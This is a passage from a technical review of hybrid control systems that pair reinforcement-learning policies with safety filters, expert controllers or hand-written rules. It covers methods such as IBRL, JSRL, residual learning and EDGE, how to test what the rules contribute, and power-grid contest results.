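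The theorem requires the same filter in training and in use, and it covers only the return that training eventually reaches. A cautious filter that blocks some safe actions can still lower that return. Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on two simulated driving tasks with five training runs each. One filter checked by simulation that its fallback could still stop the vehicle. It allowed no violations, and policies trained with it matched or beat those trained without a filter. A second filter relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations. *FAITH* (2026) also trains its filter from data, and notes that its version of the equivalence result guarantees nothing for such a filter.

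### What to store when a rule overrides an action

A learning algorithm works from records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If a filter changes the action, the designer must decide which action to record. In the earlier example of the car behind a lorry, the policy proposes accelerating at 1.2 metres per second squared and a projection filter reduces this to 1.0. Krasowski and colleagues describe four options.

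| Stored for learning | Record in the example | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1.2, with the reward that 1.0 earned | What its proposals lead to behind this filter |
| Proposed action and penalty | 1.2, with that reward minus a penalty | To propose safe actions by itself |
| Executed action | 1.0, with its own reward | The true effect of 1.0, and nothing about 1.2 |
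| Both | The second and third records together | A mixture of the two |

With the first option, a proposal of 3.0 earns the same reward as 1.2, because the filter turns both into 1.0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The reward doesn't favor 1.2, so the policy's proposals can drift further into the unsafe range. This does no harm until someone removes the filter. A penalty proportional to the square of the correction restores the difference in reward, since it subtracts 0.04 units for 1.2 and 4 units for 3.0.

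Some designers build the projection into the policy network and compute how the executed action changes with the proposal. In this design, aliasing removes the learning signal directly. If the proposal rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the executed action stays at 1.0, so the derivative is zero. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage here than when the filter was part of the environment. With a suitable penalty, however, the built-in projection matched or beat the environment filter on a range of tasks.

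On the quadrotor task described earlier, Krasowski and colleagues got the highest reward and the fewest interventions by storing the proposal with a penalty. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because a replacement can differ greatly from anything the policy would have done. The problem was clearest with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which assumes its data come from the current policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend storing executed actions only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from another controller's data.

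The penalty also changes the goal of training. In the drone tests by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 lowered the return with the filter from 214.1 to 202.4.

### Choosing the action with the higher estimated value

A queryable expert, meaning a controller that can propose an action in any state, can demonstrate the task to the policy, whereas a filter only corrects the policy. The expert may be a hand-written control law or a network that imitates one (the section on power grids covers imitation of a rule-based agent). None of the four methods below guarantees safety.

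Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, introduced IBRL for robots, with an expert network trained on human demonstrations. At each step:

1. The expert proposes $a_E$ and the policy proposes $a_\pi$.
2. The critic estimates the value $Q$ of both, and the robot carries out the one with the higher estimate.
3. The learner stores the executed action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
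4. The critic's estimate for the executed action moves towards
$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \{a'_E,\, a'_\pi\}} Q(s', a').$$
5. The policy changes towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

Early in training, using the expert in step 4 helps the critic recognise good states before the policy can make use of them. If the expert would earn 8 from the next state and the untrained policy only 1, the critic learns from the expert's 8. Leaving the expert out of step 4 slowed learning more than leaving it out of step 2.

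The policy can also outperform its expert. In one test, a robot had to pick up a block that was only partly visible to its camera at the start. The imitation network never succeeded, but IBRL succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to teams of robots that learn from one human demonstrator.

### Handing over during an episode or after a warm start

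In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (JSRL; Uchendu, Xiao et al., 2022), the expert controls the first $h$ steps of each episode and the policy controls the rest. At first, the expert controls the whole episode. Each time their combined performance passes a threshold, $h$ decreases, until the policy acts alone.

Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time. Random exploration succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the expert makes the first 19 choices, the policy finds the last one in half of its attempts. Once the policy has learned that choice, the expert can leave it the 19th as well, and so on back to the first. Uchendu and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, simple random exploration needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with episode length. With an expert the growth is only polynomial, provided the expert visits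 the states that the best policy would visit, even if it acts poorly in them. An expert that doesn't visit those states, such as one that stands still in a maze, can make learning slower than random exploration.

Choosing $h$ at random in each episode gave similar final results, though learning was slower at first. Another variant, the warm start, lets the expert act alone for a fixed share of the training run, then gives the learned policy control for the rest. The original paper contrasts JSRL with this approach, in which a fixed controller only collects data.

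### Learning a correction

Residual learning, covered earlier for run-time control, trains the policy to add a correction to the expert's action. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) store the correction as the action in the replay buffer, rather than the sum that the robot executes. This works because the expert always gives the same action in the same state, so the learner can treat the expert as part of the environment.

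Their robot had to insert a block between two standing blocks. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-made controller and the residual version both succeeded in all 20 trials. When they were misaligned, the controller succeeded in 2 trials and the residual version in 15, after less than three hours of training. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) developed the same idea in parallel and improved imperfect controllers on six simulated manipulation tasks. Both methods rely on exploration to find useful corrections. *Res-HIL* (2026) instead has a person step in where the base policy fails and learns from the person's corrections.

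### Mixing the two at random

EDGE comes from Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*. It uses several critics and gives each proposed action a cautious score,

$$\check Q(s,a) = Q_{\min} - \kappa\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}),$$

where $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest estimates and $\kappa$ sets the penalty for disagreement. The expert then acts with probability

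$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\check Q(s,\,a_E) - \check Q(s,\,a_\pi))/\tau}},$$

where a larger $\tau$ brings the choice closer to a coin toss.

Suppose two critics value the expert's action at 9 and 10 and the policy's at 8 and 12. The policy's action has the higher average, but the critics disagree more about it. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the expert's action scores 8.5 and the policy's scores 6. With $\tau = 2.5$, the expert acts 73% of the time.

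EDGE stores the executed action. When Berthelot and colleagues stored the policy's proposal instead, return on a tank-control task fell from about 240 to 210. A fixed filter always turns the same proposal into the same action, but EDGE's choice is random, so these records paired the policy's proposals with results that the expert's actions had produced.

### A comparison on four tasks

Berthelot and colleagues compared these methods under the same conditions. Each method used the SAC learning algorithm, had 30 tuning trials, and trained for a million steps. The researchers did 100 training runs per method on three tasks and 50 on the fourth.

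In the aircraft task, a plane has to follow a circle, and a crash ends the episode. The expert is a PID controller, a standard feedback law, whose fixed settings are poorly suited to a constantly turning target. In the tank task, two pumps control the levels in four linked tanks, and the expert is a well-tuned PID controller. The furnace task involves slow heating in several zones, and the expert is a PID controller of middling quality. In the running task, the expert for a simulated cheetah is a fixed rhythmic movement pattern that uses no feedback.

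The learning methods' scores are averages over the middle half of the runs. The experts' scores are plain averages over 16 to 20 runs.

| Method | Aircraft | Running | Tanks | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 291 | 246 | 4,315 |
| SAC without an expert | −6,099 | 666.9 | 243.1 | 5,406 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 239.4 | 5,413 |
| JSRL, gradual handover | 9,291 | 817.5 | 239.0 | 5,405 |
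| JSRL, warm start | 9,651 | 773.5 | 237.2 | 5,409 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 738.8 | 250.4 | 5,424 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 242.7 | 5,416 |

Adding an expert made a very large difference on the aircraft task, where SAC alone failed, and a useful one on the running task. On the furnace task it added at most 0.3%. No method was best on all four tasks. Residual SAC scored highest on the tanks and furnace tasks, but lowest of the five expert-guided methods on the aircraft and running tasks.

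### Three ways in which expert guidance fails

IBRL can suffer from what Berthelot and colleagues call a critic blind spot. Suppose that in some state the critic values the expert's action at 10 and the policy's at 8, although the policy's is really worth 11. IBRL runs the expert's action every time, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate of 8. Meanwhile, the policy keeps adjusting to the critic's uncorrected estimates. Such states are common when the expert is very good. EDGE avoids the problem by sometimes running the policy's action even when the critic rates it lower.

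The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it limits final performance. IBRL scored 1.5% below plain SAC on the tanks, with a one-sided $p$-value of 0.031, and the same test on the furnace found no such effect. Both JSRL variants also scored below SAC on the tanks, although they do not choose actions by estimated value, so IBRL's lower score may have another cause. In shorter aircraft runs of 300,000 steps, always taking the action with the higher estimated value scored 2,293. Random mixing raised this to 6,109, the disagreement penalty to 5,468, and both together to 6,230. After a million steps, however, IBRL slightly outscored EDGE on that task, so the mechanism seems mainly to slow learning there. Hu and colleagues warned in 2023 that IBRL could exclude the best action, and proposed choosing actions at random, weighted by estimated value.

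Residual SAC's correction can be too small to override the expert. If actions and corrections both range from −1 to 1 and the expert commands 1, the sum cannot fall below 0, even if the right action is −1. More training cannot remove this limit. Berthelot and colleagues use it to explain why Residual SAC reached only 3,211 on the aircraft task, against about 9,300 to 9,650 for the other expert-guided methods. But the expert alone scored 4,766, which Residual SAC could reproduce with a correction of zero. The limit therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless the gap between Residual SAC and the expert is due to chance, which is possible because the expert's results varied a lot. With the well-tuned tank controller, small corrections were enough, and Residual SAC matched the expert from the first evaluation.

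The warm start depends on the quality of the expert. A badly tuned expert fills the learner's memory with states that a bad controller reaches, and after the handover the expert can no longer guide the policy in other states. To test this, the researchers distorted the expert's settings during training. At a distortion level of 0.5, the warm start scored −6,590 on the aircraft task, compared with −4,745 for EDGE. The warm start also lost most of its score on the running task, while no other expert-guided method had a comparable drop.

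These runs lasted only 300,000 steps, so −6,590 is not directly comparable with the 9,651 in the table. But EDGE had reached 6,230 in the same number of steps with a properly tuned expert, so the distorted settings clearly caused most of the difference. EDGE beat the warm start under these conditions, but neither controller would be usable.

Two other tests disturbed the system after training by adding a constant error to the expert's actions or random noise to the observations. On the aircraft task, Residual SAC was the only method whose return stayed positive. Without disturbances, it had been the worst of the five methods and the warm start had been the best, so a builder choosing by undisturbed score would not have picked Residual SAC.

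### A rule for choosing a method

Berthelot and colleagues turn these results into a decision rule based on the expert's quality, whether failure ends the episode, and which disturbances the builder expects. They define quality as the expert's return divided by the return of SAC without an expert. A short pilot run can estimate this ratio.

| Situation | Recommended | Known to fail |
|---|---|---|
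| Quality above about 90%, failure does not end the episode | Residual SAC | IBRL |
| Quality below about 60%, failure does not end the episode | IBRL, JSRL with gradual handover | Residual SAC |
| Failure ends the episode | JSRL with gradual handover, EDGE | Residual SAC |
| Badly tuned expert during training | JSRL with gradual handover, EDGE | JSRL with warm start |
| Action errors or sensor noise in use | Residual SAC | None listed |

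The first three rows assume no disturbances. The researchers found no method that was best overall when the expert is badly tuned and disturbances are likely during use.

The rule summarises results from four simulated tasks, and nobody has yet tested it on others. Some rows are based on a single task. The third row omits IBRL and the warm start, which scored highest on the only task of that kind. The paper's figures for expert quality also don't fit its stated definition. They are 98% for the tanks, 80% for the furnace, 50% for the aircraft and 36% for running, which match the expert's return divided by that of the best learning method. By the stated definition, the aircraft expert's quality would be negative, because SAC's return on that task was negative.

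In some cases the best choice is to deploy the expert alone. Berthelot and colleagues recommend this for the tanks and the furnace, at least within a million training steps. The results support this for the tanks, where the expert scored 246 with a standard error of about 10, so none of the learning methods was clearly better. But on the furnace, every learning method beat the expert by about 25%, including SAC without an expert, so a builder could train a policy without using the expert.

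## Designing a test that shows what the rules contribute

To find out whether an expert would do just as well without the policy, a builder has to test the expert alone. The full test plan has six steps:

1. Set aside the test scenarios before anyone writes or tunes a rule.
2. Tune the rules and the policy on other scenarios, with similar effort for each.
3. Freeze both, then run four versions on the test scenarios: neither component, rules alone, policy alone, and both.
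4. Remove each rule in turn and vary each threshold, without using the results to change the controller.
5. Repeat the main comparison on scenarios of a different kind.
6. Search separately for conditions that an attacker would choose.

### Four versions of the controller

"Neither" means a default action, such as leaving a power grid as it is. Suppose the four versions have these scores:

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
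|---|---|---|
| Without the rules | 0 | 20 |
| With the rules | 45 | 50 |

The hybrid controller scores 50 points more than doing nothing, 30 more than the policy alone, and only 5 more than the rules alone. Separately, then, the rules gain 45 points over doing nothing and the policy gains 20. The combined gain is 50 rather than 65, probably because the two parts rescue many of the same scenarios. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) has no policy-alone version, so its comparison can show what the policy adds to the rules but not what the rules add to the policy.

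Berthelot and colleagues require a combined method to beat both the expert alone and the policy alone on every task where either leaves room for improvement. A score of 50, which is a 5-point gain, meets this standard only if the gain is not due to chance. Testers should run every version on the same scenarios with the same random seeds and compare the scores scenario by scenario. If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, 24 scenarios give a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points around the average difference, which is too wide to distinguish a gain of 5 from zero. With 250 scenarios, the interval shrinks to about ±2.5 points.

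The rules-alone version needs proper tuning too. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a conventional controller scored −291.56 on an industrial benchmark with its standard settings. With settings discovered by a learned policy, the same controller matched the best policy, which scored −204.92. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) compares rules written by AI coding agents with the best learned policy on each of 13 tasks. The rules won on eight, tied on two and lost on three. A simple way to avoid a weak baseline is to tune it on separate development tasks before the final test, as *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) does by choosing a fixed setting from 24 candidates.

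Engineers should train the policy-alone version without the rules. Switching the rules off after training instead measures how much the policy has come to depend on them. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by removing a drone's safety layer only after training in one test and only during training in another.

### Removing one rule at a time

The same distinction matters in an ablation, a test that removes a single rule. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) tests a rule that returns substations to their original layout when the grid is calm, using a simulated grid with 14 substations and five training runs for each version.

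| Version | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Trained and used with the rule | 88.8% |
| Trained with the rule, used without it | 34.0% |
| Trained and used without the rule | 78.6% |

Switching the rule off after training makes its benefit look like 55 percentage points. Retraining without it shows a benefit of about 10 points, because the policy learns to manage without the rule. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) also retrains after removing each of its traffic rules, which act through the reward. Removing the following-distance rule raised violations of that rule from 5.9% to 8.0% and barely affected violations of the other rules.

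An ablation can also lead engineers to delete a useful rule if the test conditions rarely trigger it. In the grid study, another rule reconnects power lines after an outage. In ordinary operation, it acted less than once in 200 episodes after training and made no clear difference. When a simulated opponent disconnected lines, the rule acted three or four times per episode. Policies trained and used with it survived 5.7% of the time steps on average, compared with 3.8% for policies that never had it.

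Rules can also overlap. When van der Sar and colleagues raised only the activation threshold, from 0.95 to 0.99, completion increased from 78.6% to 92.6%. But in a controller with five other changes, completion was higher at 0.95 (96.3%) than at 0.99 (94.0%). Testers should therefore try both adding each rule to the plain controller and removing it from the complete one.

A rule might help just because it interrupts the policy occasionally. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, tests this with a schedule that intervenes about as often as the learned rule, on 23% of occasions, but always with the same action. The learned rule raised the overall score by 0.028, with an interval above zero. The schedule raised it by 0.008, with an interval that included zero. In a direct comparison, the learned rule scored 0.020 higher than the schedule, but the interval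 ran from −0.004 to 0.044, so this does not prove that the learned rule is better.

### Sweeping the thresholds

A result at only one threshold may reflect a lucky setting. The grid study tests a range of values for the activation threshold, the line load above which the policy acts. The table shows the share of episodes completed in runs without an opponent.

| Threshold in use | Trained at 0.80 | Trained at 0.90 | Trained at 0.95 | Trained at 0.99 |
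|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.0% | 10.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.90 | 56.8% | 46.6% | 42.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.95 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| 0.99 | 60.6% | 75.6% | 91.6% | 92.6% |

The threshold applied when the policy runs matters far more than the one applied in training. Even the policy trained at 0.80 completed 64.6% of episodes when it acted only above 0.95. A team that tuned the run-time threshold for its own controller and left a competing controller at 0.80 could report a large gain without having learned a better policy.

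The best result is in the corner of the table, so the sweep does not show where performance peaks. Van der Sar and colleagues expect performance to fall at thresholds above 1.0, where lines may fail before the policy acts. A good sweep continues until results get worse on both sides of the best setting. If results stay good over a wide range, small errors in the threshold will do little harm.

### Three kinds of new test

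"We tested it on new data" can mean three things, and each supports a different claim.

| What is new | Example for a power grid | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | The same January week with different random line failures | The controller did not just have good luck in these scenarios |
| Scenarios from the same source | Other weeks from the same grid and years | It works in operation that resembles the development data |
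| The kind of scenario | Another grid, or a heatwave when development covered only mild weather | It copes with this particular change |

Sayyed and Sinha's spin-recovery test belongs in the top row because all 1,000 runs repeated the same manoeuvre, with random starting values drawn from fixed ranges. Even this kind of test can expose an unreliable result. During stress tests for *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, one run scored 301.5 on the evaluator's seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes.

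For network controllers, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends holding out whole situations, such as high-load days, link failures and rare congestion, as well as seeds. A change of conditions can greatly increase the failure rate. In *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a policy for a simulated car failed in 13.7% of episodes with exact sensors and in 85.7% with random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range. A good result under noise would still provide little evidence of how a policy handles other changes, such as slippery ground.

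### How rules leak test information

Tuning a rule's threshold on the test scenarios is the most obvious way to fit the rule to the test. Suppose 20 thresholds all have a true score of 45, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest measured score will be about 50.6 on average. Choosing the threshold with that score creates an apparent gain as large as the policy's real contribution in the earlier example.

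*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common in machine learning, often because the official test answers are not public. It can also happen by accident. Van der Sar and colleagues set aside validation scenarios but used them both to choose the best settings and to report the 94.0% for the combined controller, so that figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

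Hard-coded times and places are harder to spot. One surveyed grid controller restores the original layout only between 3 and 6 in the morning, because the grid tends to be more stable at night. The rule may be sound engineering, but it could fail on a grid where many electric cars charge overnight. Lehna and colleagues had to remove hard-coded power lines from a competition agent before it could run on other grids. The agent's action list also came partly from simulations that imitated the competition's attacks on particular lines. A test with attacks on the same lines cannot show how well the list works when other lines fail.

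Splitting scenarios at random does not always prevent leakage. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists three ways it can happen: samples from a common source fall on both sides of the split, the two sides contain near-duplicates, or the same held-out set is queried repeatedly. In a grid test, examples could be two halves of the same storm, two almost identical summer days, and an engineer who reruns the test after every adjustment. It is therefore safer to hold out whole seasons or sites and to record which scenarios each rule's author has seen.

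Someone other than the system's builders should keep the final test. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026) describes a robot contest whose organisers forbid tuning on the published seeds and rerun the top entries on unpublished seeds before giving awards. The rerun catches tuning to particular seeds, but it would not catch a rule tied to one location if every seed uses that location. If engineers change a rule after seeing a test failure, they need a new test set.

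### What to report

An average score leaves out most of what a user needs to know about the rules.

| Measure | What to report | What a reader could otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Share of runs with at least one, and the total number | Unsafe runs with high scores |
| Severity | Typical and largest size | The difference between a 1% and a 40% overload |
| Worst decile | Mean result of the worst tenth of runs | Rare disasters behind a good average |
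| Intervention rate | Share of steps on which a rule overrides the policy | Rules that do most of the work |
| Lost performance | Score lost in runs that the policy would complete safely alone | The cost of needless interventions |
| Computing time | Mean and longest time per decision | A controller too slow for its task |

Testers should report task failures as well as safety violations, since a controller can stay safe without making progress. GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if the policy misses the goal or exceeds the safety limit. Without sensor noise, their car policy missed the goal in 10.1% of episodes and exceeded the limit in 3.7%. In total, 13.7% of episodes failed in one or both ways.

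*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows why the intervention rate matters. In one version of its pendulum controller, the safety rule overrode the policy on 80.6% of steps, so a good score would have been little evidence that the policy was good. Computing time can also change which controller is preferable. In the 14-substation grid without an opponent, a rule-based controller that simulated every listed action completed all episodes, while the standard policy completed 78.6%. But the rule-based controller took about 370 milliseconds per decision, and the policy took about 2. Both are fast enough for a simulation with five-minute steps, but the rule-based controller takes longer as the number of listed actions grows.

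### What a test without failures proves

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a controller has no failures in 300 test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. With no failures in 24 runs, the bound is about 12%, so a controller that fails once in ten runs on average could still pass. *R-BED* (2026) calculates that bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1% require 29, 299 and 2,995 clean runs. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation for drug trials that observed no side effects. At 99% confidence, the bound for 300 clean runs rises to about 1.5%.

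The bound applies to one run, however long that is. If each run simulates a week, a failure rate of 1% per run means a 41% chance of at least one failure in a year.

When some runs fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives an exact upper bound on the failure rate for any number of failures. One failure in 300 runs raises the 95% bound from 1% to about 1.6%. GS and colleagues set a limit of 5% and tested another car policy in 10,000 episodes. It failed in 4.6% of them, but the upper bound was 5.1%, so they rejected it.

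These calculations require independent runs drawn from the conditions in which the controller will operate. Suppose testers run 24 scenarios with 30 random seeds each and see no failures. Treating all 720 runs as independent gives a bound of 0.4% on the failure rate. But if the scenario almost entirely determines whether the controller fails, the test amounts to only 24 independent trials, and the bound is again about 12%. The bound also applies only to the trained policy that was tested, so supporting a claim about the training method requires testing several policies from separate training runs.

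### Why random tests say nothing about an attacker

A failure probability depends on how often each disturbance occurs. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) defines this probability under an assumed distribution of disturbances, which an attacker need not follow.

Suppose a grid controller fails only if line 7 goes down while line 12 is out for maintenance, which happens by chance once in 100,000 runs. Testers will almost certainly see no failures in 300 random runs, and their 1% bound on the rate of accidental failures will be correct. But an attacker who can disconnect line 7 only has to wait for maintenance on line 12, and will then succeed every time. More random runs would tighten that bound but would not bound the attacker's success rate.

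To test against an adaptive attacker, engineers have to search for the attacker's most damaging choice. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) uses such a search to find the network conditions with the greatest regret. If a search finds nothing, the 300-run formula does not apply either, because the search did not choose its cases at random.

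## Power grids: how much of the gain comes from the rules

In 2019 RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid, launched a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants submit a controller to keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks. Most successful entries are hybrid controllers, but several entries with little or no learning have also placed near the top. Power grids are therefore a good test of how much of a hybrid's performance comes from its rules.

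### The task

Grid2Op simulates the grid in five-minute steps. A line's loading is the current through it divided by its thermal limit, above which the line overheats. If the loading stays above 100% for three steps in a row, the line disconnects, and the controller cannot reconnect it for at least ten steps. Its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too.

Suppose three identical lines supply a city, each carrying 60 megawatts with a limit of 80. If one fails, the other two carry 90 megawatts each, 10 above their limit. Unless the controller reroutes some power within 15 minutes, they disconnect too and the city loses its supply. Engineers call this a cascading outage. To prevent it, grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. Here, each line could carry at most 53 megawatts, so that two lines could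 take over the load of three.

A controller can reroute power cheaply by switching connections inside substations, where lines meet. Each simulated substation has two busbars, conductors that lines, generators and consumers connect to. Moving some of these connections to the second busbar splits the substation in two and changes the paths the power takes. Changing the output of power stations can also reduce the load on lines, but it costs more.

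A single substation can have tens of thousands of possible layouts. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) counts them for the largest substation in a contest grid with 36 substations. That substation connects 12 lines, four generators and one load. Each of these 17 connections can go to either of two busbars, which gives $2^{17}$ arrangements. Half are mirror images of the others, which leaves 65,536, and 31 of these would cut off a generator or the load from every line. The remaining 65,505 layouts make up about 98% of all switching actions on the grid.

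For one of the 2020 contests, the organisers added an opponent that disconnects lines chosen quasi-randomly from a list of ten. This roughly tests the N-1 criterion, but unlike the attackers in the next section, the opponent does not learn to exploit a controller's rules. In this contest, doing nothing scores 0, completing every scenario scores 80, and a score of 100 also requires the lowest running costs. An immediate blackout scores −100.

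### How a typical agent works

The Huawei team binbinchen, which came second in the contest with the opponent, built its policy in four stages:

1. A search program simulated all 66,918 switching actions whenever a line passed 92.5% of its limit, and recorded the best one. The team kept 208 of the actions that came up most often.
2. A rule-based agent ran through many scenarios. Whenever a line passed 90%, it simulated the listed actions and took the one that led to the lowest peak loading.
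3. A neural network learned to imitate the rule-based agent. Its first choice matched the agent's in about 37% of cases, but the agent's action was among its top 20 in 92%.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the network further, starting from the imitation.

Rules also surround the policy when the finished agent runs. The version that Lehna and colleagues built works roughly like this:

```
at every step:
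    reconnect any line whose waiting time is over
    if the highest loading is above 90%:
        simulate the policy's actions, most probable first
        carry out the first suitable one
    else if it is below 80% and the layout has changed:
        simulate restoring each changed substation
        carry out the best restoration if it beats doing nothing
    else:
        do nothing
```

PowRL, an agent developed by Chauhan and colleagues, uses similar rules. It first simulates taking no action and calls the policy only if the predicted loading is too high.

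This makes it hard to separate the policy from the rules. In binbinchen's design, a rule-based search chose the policy's actions and a rule-based agent supplied its first training data. Removing the run-time rules would leave both influences in place.

### The 2022 league table

Chauhan and colleagues compared PowRL with earlier agents on three sets of contest scenarios. The online and offline sets each have 24 weeks and include the opponent. The organisers kept the online set hidden from entrants, who could use the offline set to check their agents. The third set comes from an earlier contest without an opponent and has ten scenarios of three days each.

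| Agent | Online | Offline | No opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.34 | 50.09 |
| Expert heuristic | 22.53 | 51.44 | 50.1 |
| lujixiang, third in 2020 | 45 | 53.96 | not given |
| binbinchen, second in 2020 | 52.42 | 3.96 | 51.1 |
| Baidu's rl_agent, first in 2020 | 61.05 | 61.06 | 96.4 |
| PowRL | 61.48 | 59.69 | 96.4 |

PowRL leads rl_agent by 0.43 points online and trails it by 1.37 offline. These are single scores with no measure of random variation. Lehna and colleagues later ran other agents on the contest's test weeks with 30 random seeds, and each agent's scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. A lead of 0.43 is therefore no evidence that PowRL is the better agent. However, PowRL reached its online score without paying for changes in generator output, which rl_agent did in some difficult weeks.

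The apparent benefit of learning also depends on the scenarios. PowRL beat the expert heuristic, a purely rule-based agent, by 39 points on the online scenarios but by only 8 on the offline ones, although the two sets come from a similar statistical distribution.

The expert heuristic is a separate agent rather than PowRL with its policy removed. The comparison omits PowRL's rules alone, its policy alone, and any version with one rule removed. The score of 61.48 therefore reflects the whole system, including the 240 actions that the researchers selected through simulation.

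In the table, Binbinchen's score falls from 52.42 to 3.96. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and point out that the agent also barely beat doing nothing when there was no opponent. But a software change may have caused some or all of the fall, because Lehna and colleagues found that the same learned agent did poorly on all 30 seeds under version 1.7.1 of the simulator.

The team's rule-based agent held up better on the newer version. It scored 44.69 in the online contest and between 30.46 and 47.42 in the later tests.

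### Better rules close the gap

In the 2020 contest, binbinchen's learned agent scored 7.7 points more than the rule-based agent it had imitated. Lehna and colleagues asked whether better rules could match a learned agent, and improved the rule-based agent in two ways.

One change was to restore the original layout when the grid is calm, as in the program above. The other was an N-1 search for actions that would keep the grid stable even if a line failed immediately afterwards:

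$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_l \hat\rho_{\max}(a, l),$$

where $\hat\rho_{\max}(a, l)$ is the highest simulated loading anywhere on the grid after action $a$ and the loss of line $l$. Suppose action A lowers the peak loading to 85%, but the loss of one particular line would then raise it to 120%. Action B lowers the peak only to 92%, but no single loss would raise it above 98%. An ordinary search picks A, and the N-1 search picks B.

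The N-1 search ran in advance and added 300 actions to the original 208. The improved rule-based agent tries the new actions first. Lehna and colleagues then trained a new agent on all 508 actions and gave it the same reconnection and restoration rules. They ran every agent on 24 contest weeks with 30 seeds.

| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
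| Expert heuristic | 26.45 | 4.52 |
| Original rules | 38.44 | 4.19 |
| Rules with N-1 search | 41.88 | 4.11 |
| Rules with N-1 search and layout restoration | 48.90 | 4.67 |
| Learned hybrid with N-1 actions and layout restoration | 49.12 | 4.08 |

The changes to the rules added 10.5 points, about two thirds of them from layout restoration. The N-1 search added 3.4 points, but some of that gain may come from having a longer action list, since the researchers did not test 300 extra actions chosen another way.

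Replacing the rule-based choice of action with the learned policy added 0.22 points (p = 0.85). The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −2.0 to 2.5 points. Learning may therefore have helped or hurt slightly, but on these weeks any gain from it was far smaller than the gain from the rules. The interval covers only random variation within these 24 weeks.

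Luck could explain much of the 7.7-point lead in the contest. The lead is the difference between two single scores, each with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so it has a standard deviation of about 6. Binbinchen had also put more work into its learned agent than into its rules, and the lead disappeared once similar work went into the rules.

The learned hybrid was still faster. It ranks all 508 actions together and can stop at the first suitable one, while the rule-based agent works through its lists in a fixed order. In one July week, the hybrid also kept the grid closer to its original layout. The rule-based agent kept changing the layout late that week, possibly because the loading hovered around the agent's 90% threshold. Such frequent switching would be undesirable in a real substation.

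### Training with and without the rules

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to build *RL2Grid*, a benchmark on the same simulator. They trained three standard learning algorithms, PPO, DQN and SAC, with and without rules. The idle rule does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. The restoration rule uses the same threshold but restores the original layout during calm periods before going idle. Each episode simulates a month in about 8,000 steps.

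The table shows how much of the month PPO survived on average, over five training runs for each version.

| Grid | No rules | Idle rule | Restoration rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and opponent | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, opponent and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

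The other algorithms sometimes gained even more. DQN's survival on the smallest grid rose from 7% to 86% with the idle rule. Every version had the same 48-hour training limit, and those with rules completed considerably fewer training steps because the rules took time to compute, so longer training does not explain these gains.

Restoring the layout beat leaving it alone (the idle rule) with all three algorithms on the three larger grids. On the smallest grid, the idle rule won every time. SAC survived 16% of the month there with restoration, 56% with the idle rule and 17% with no rules.

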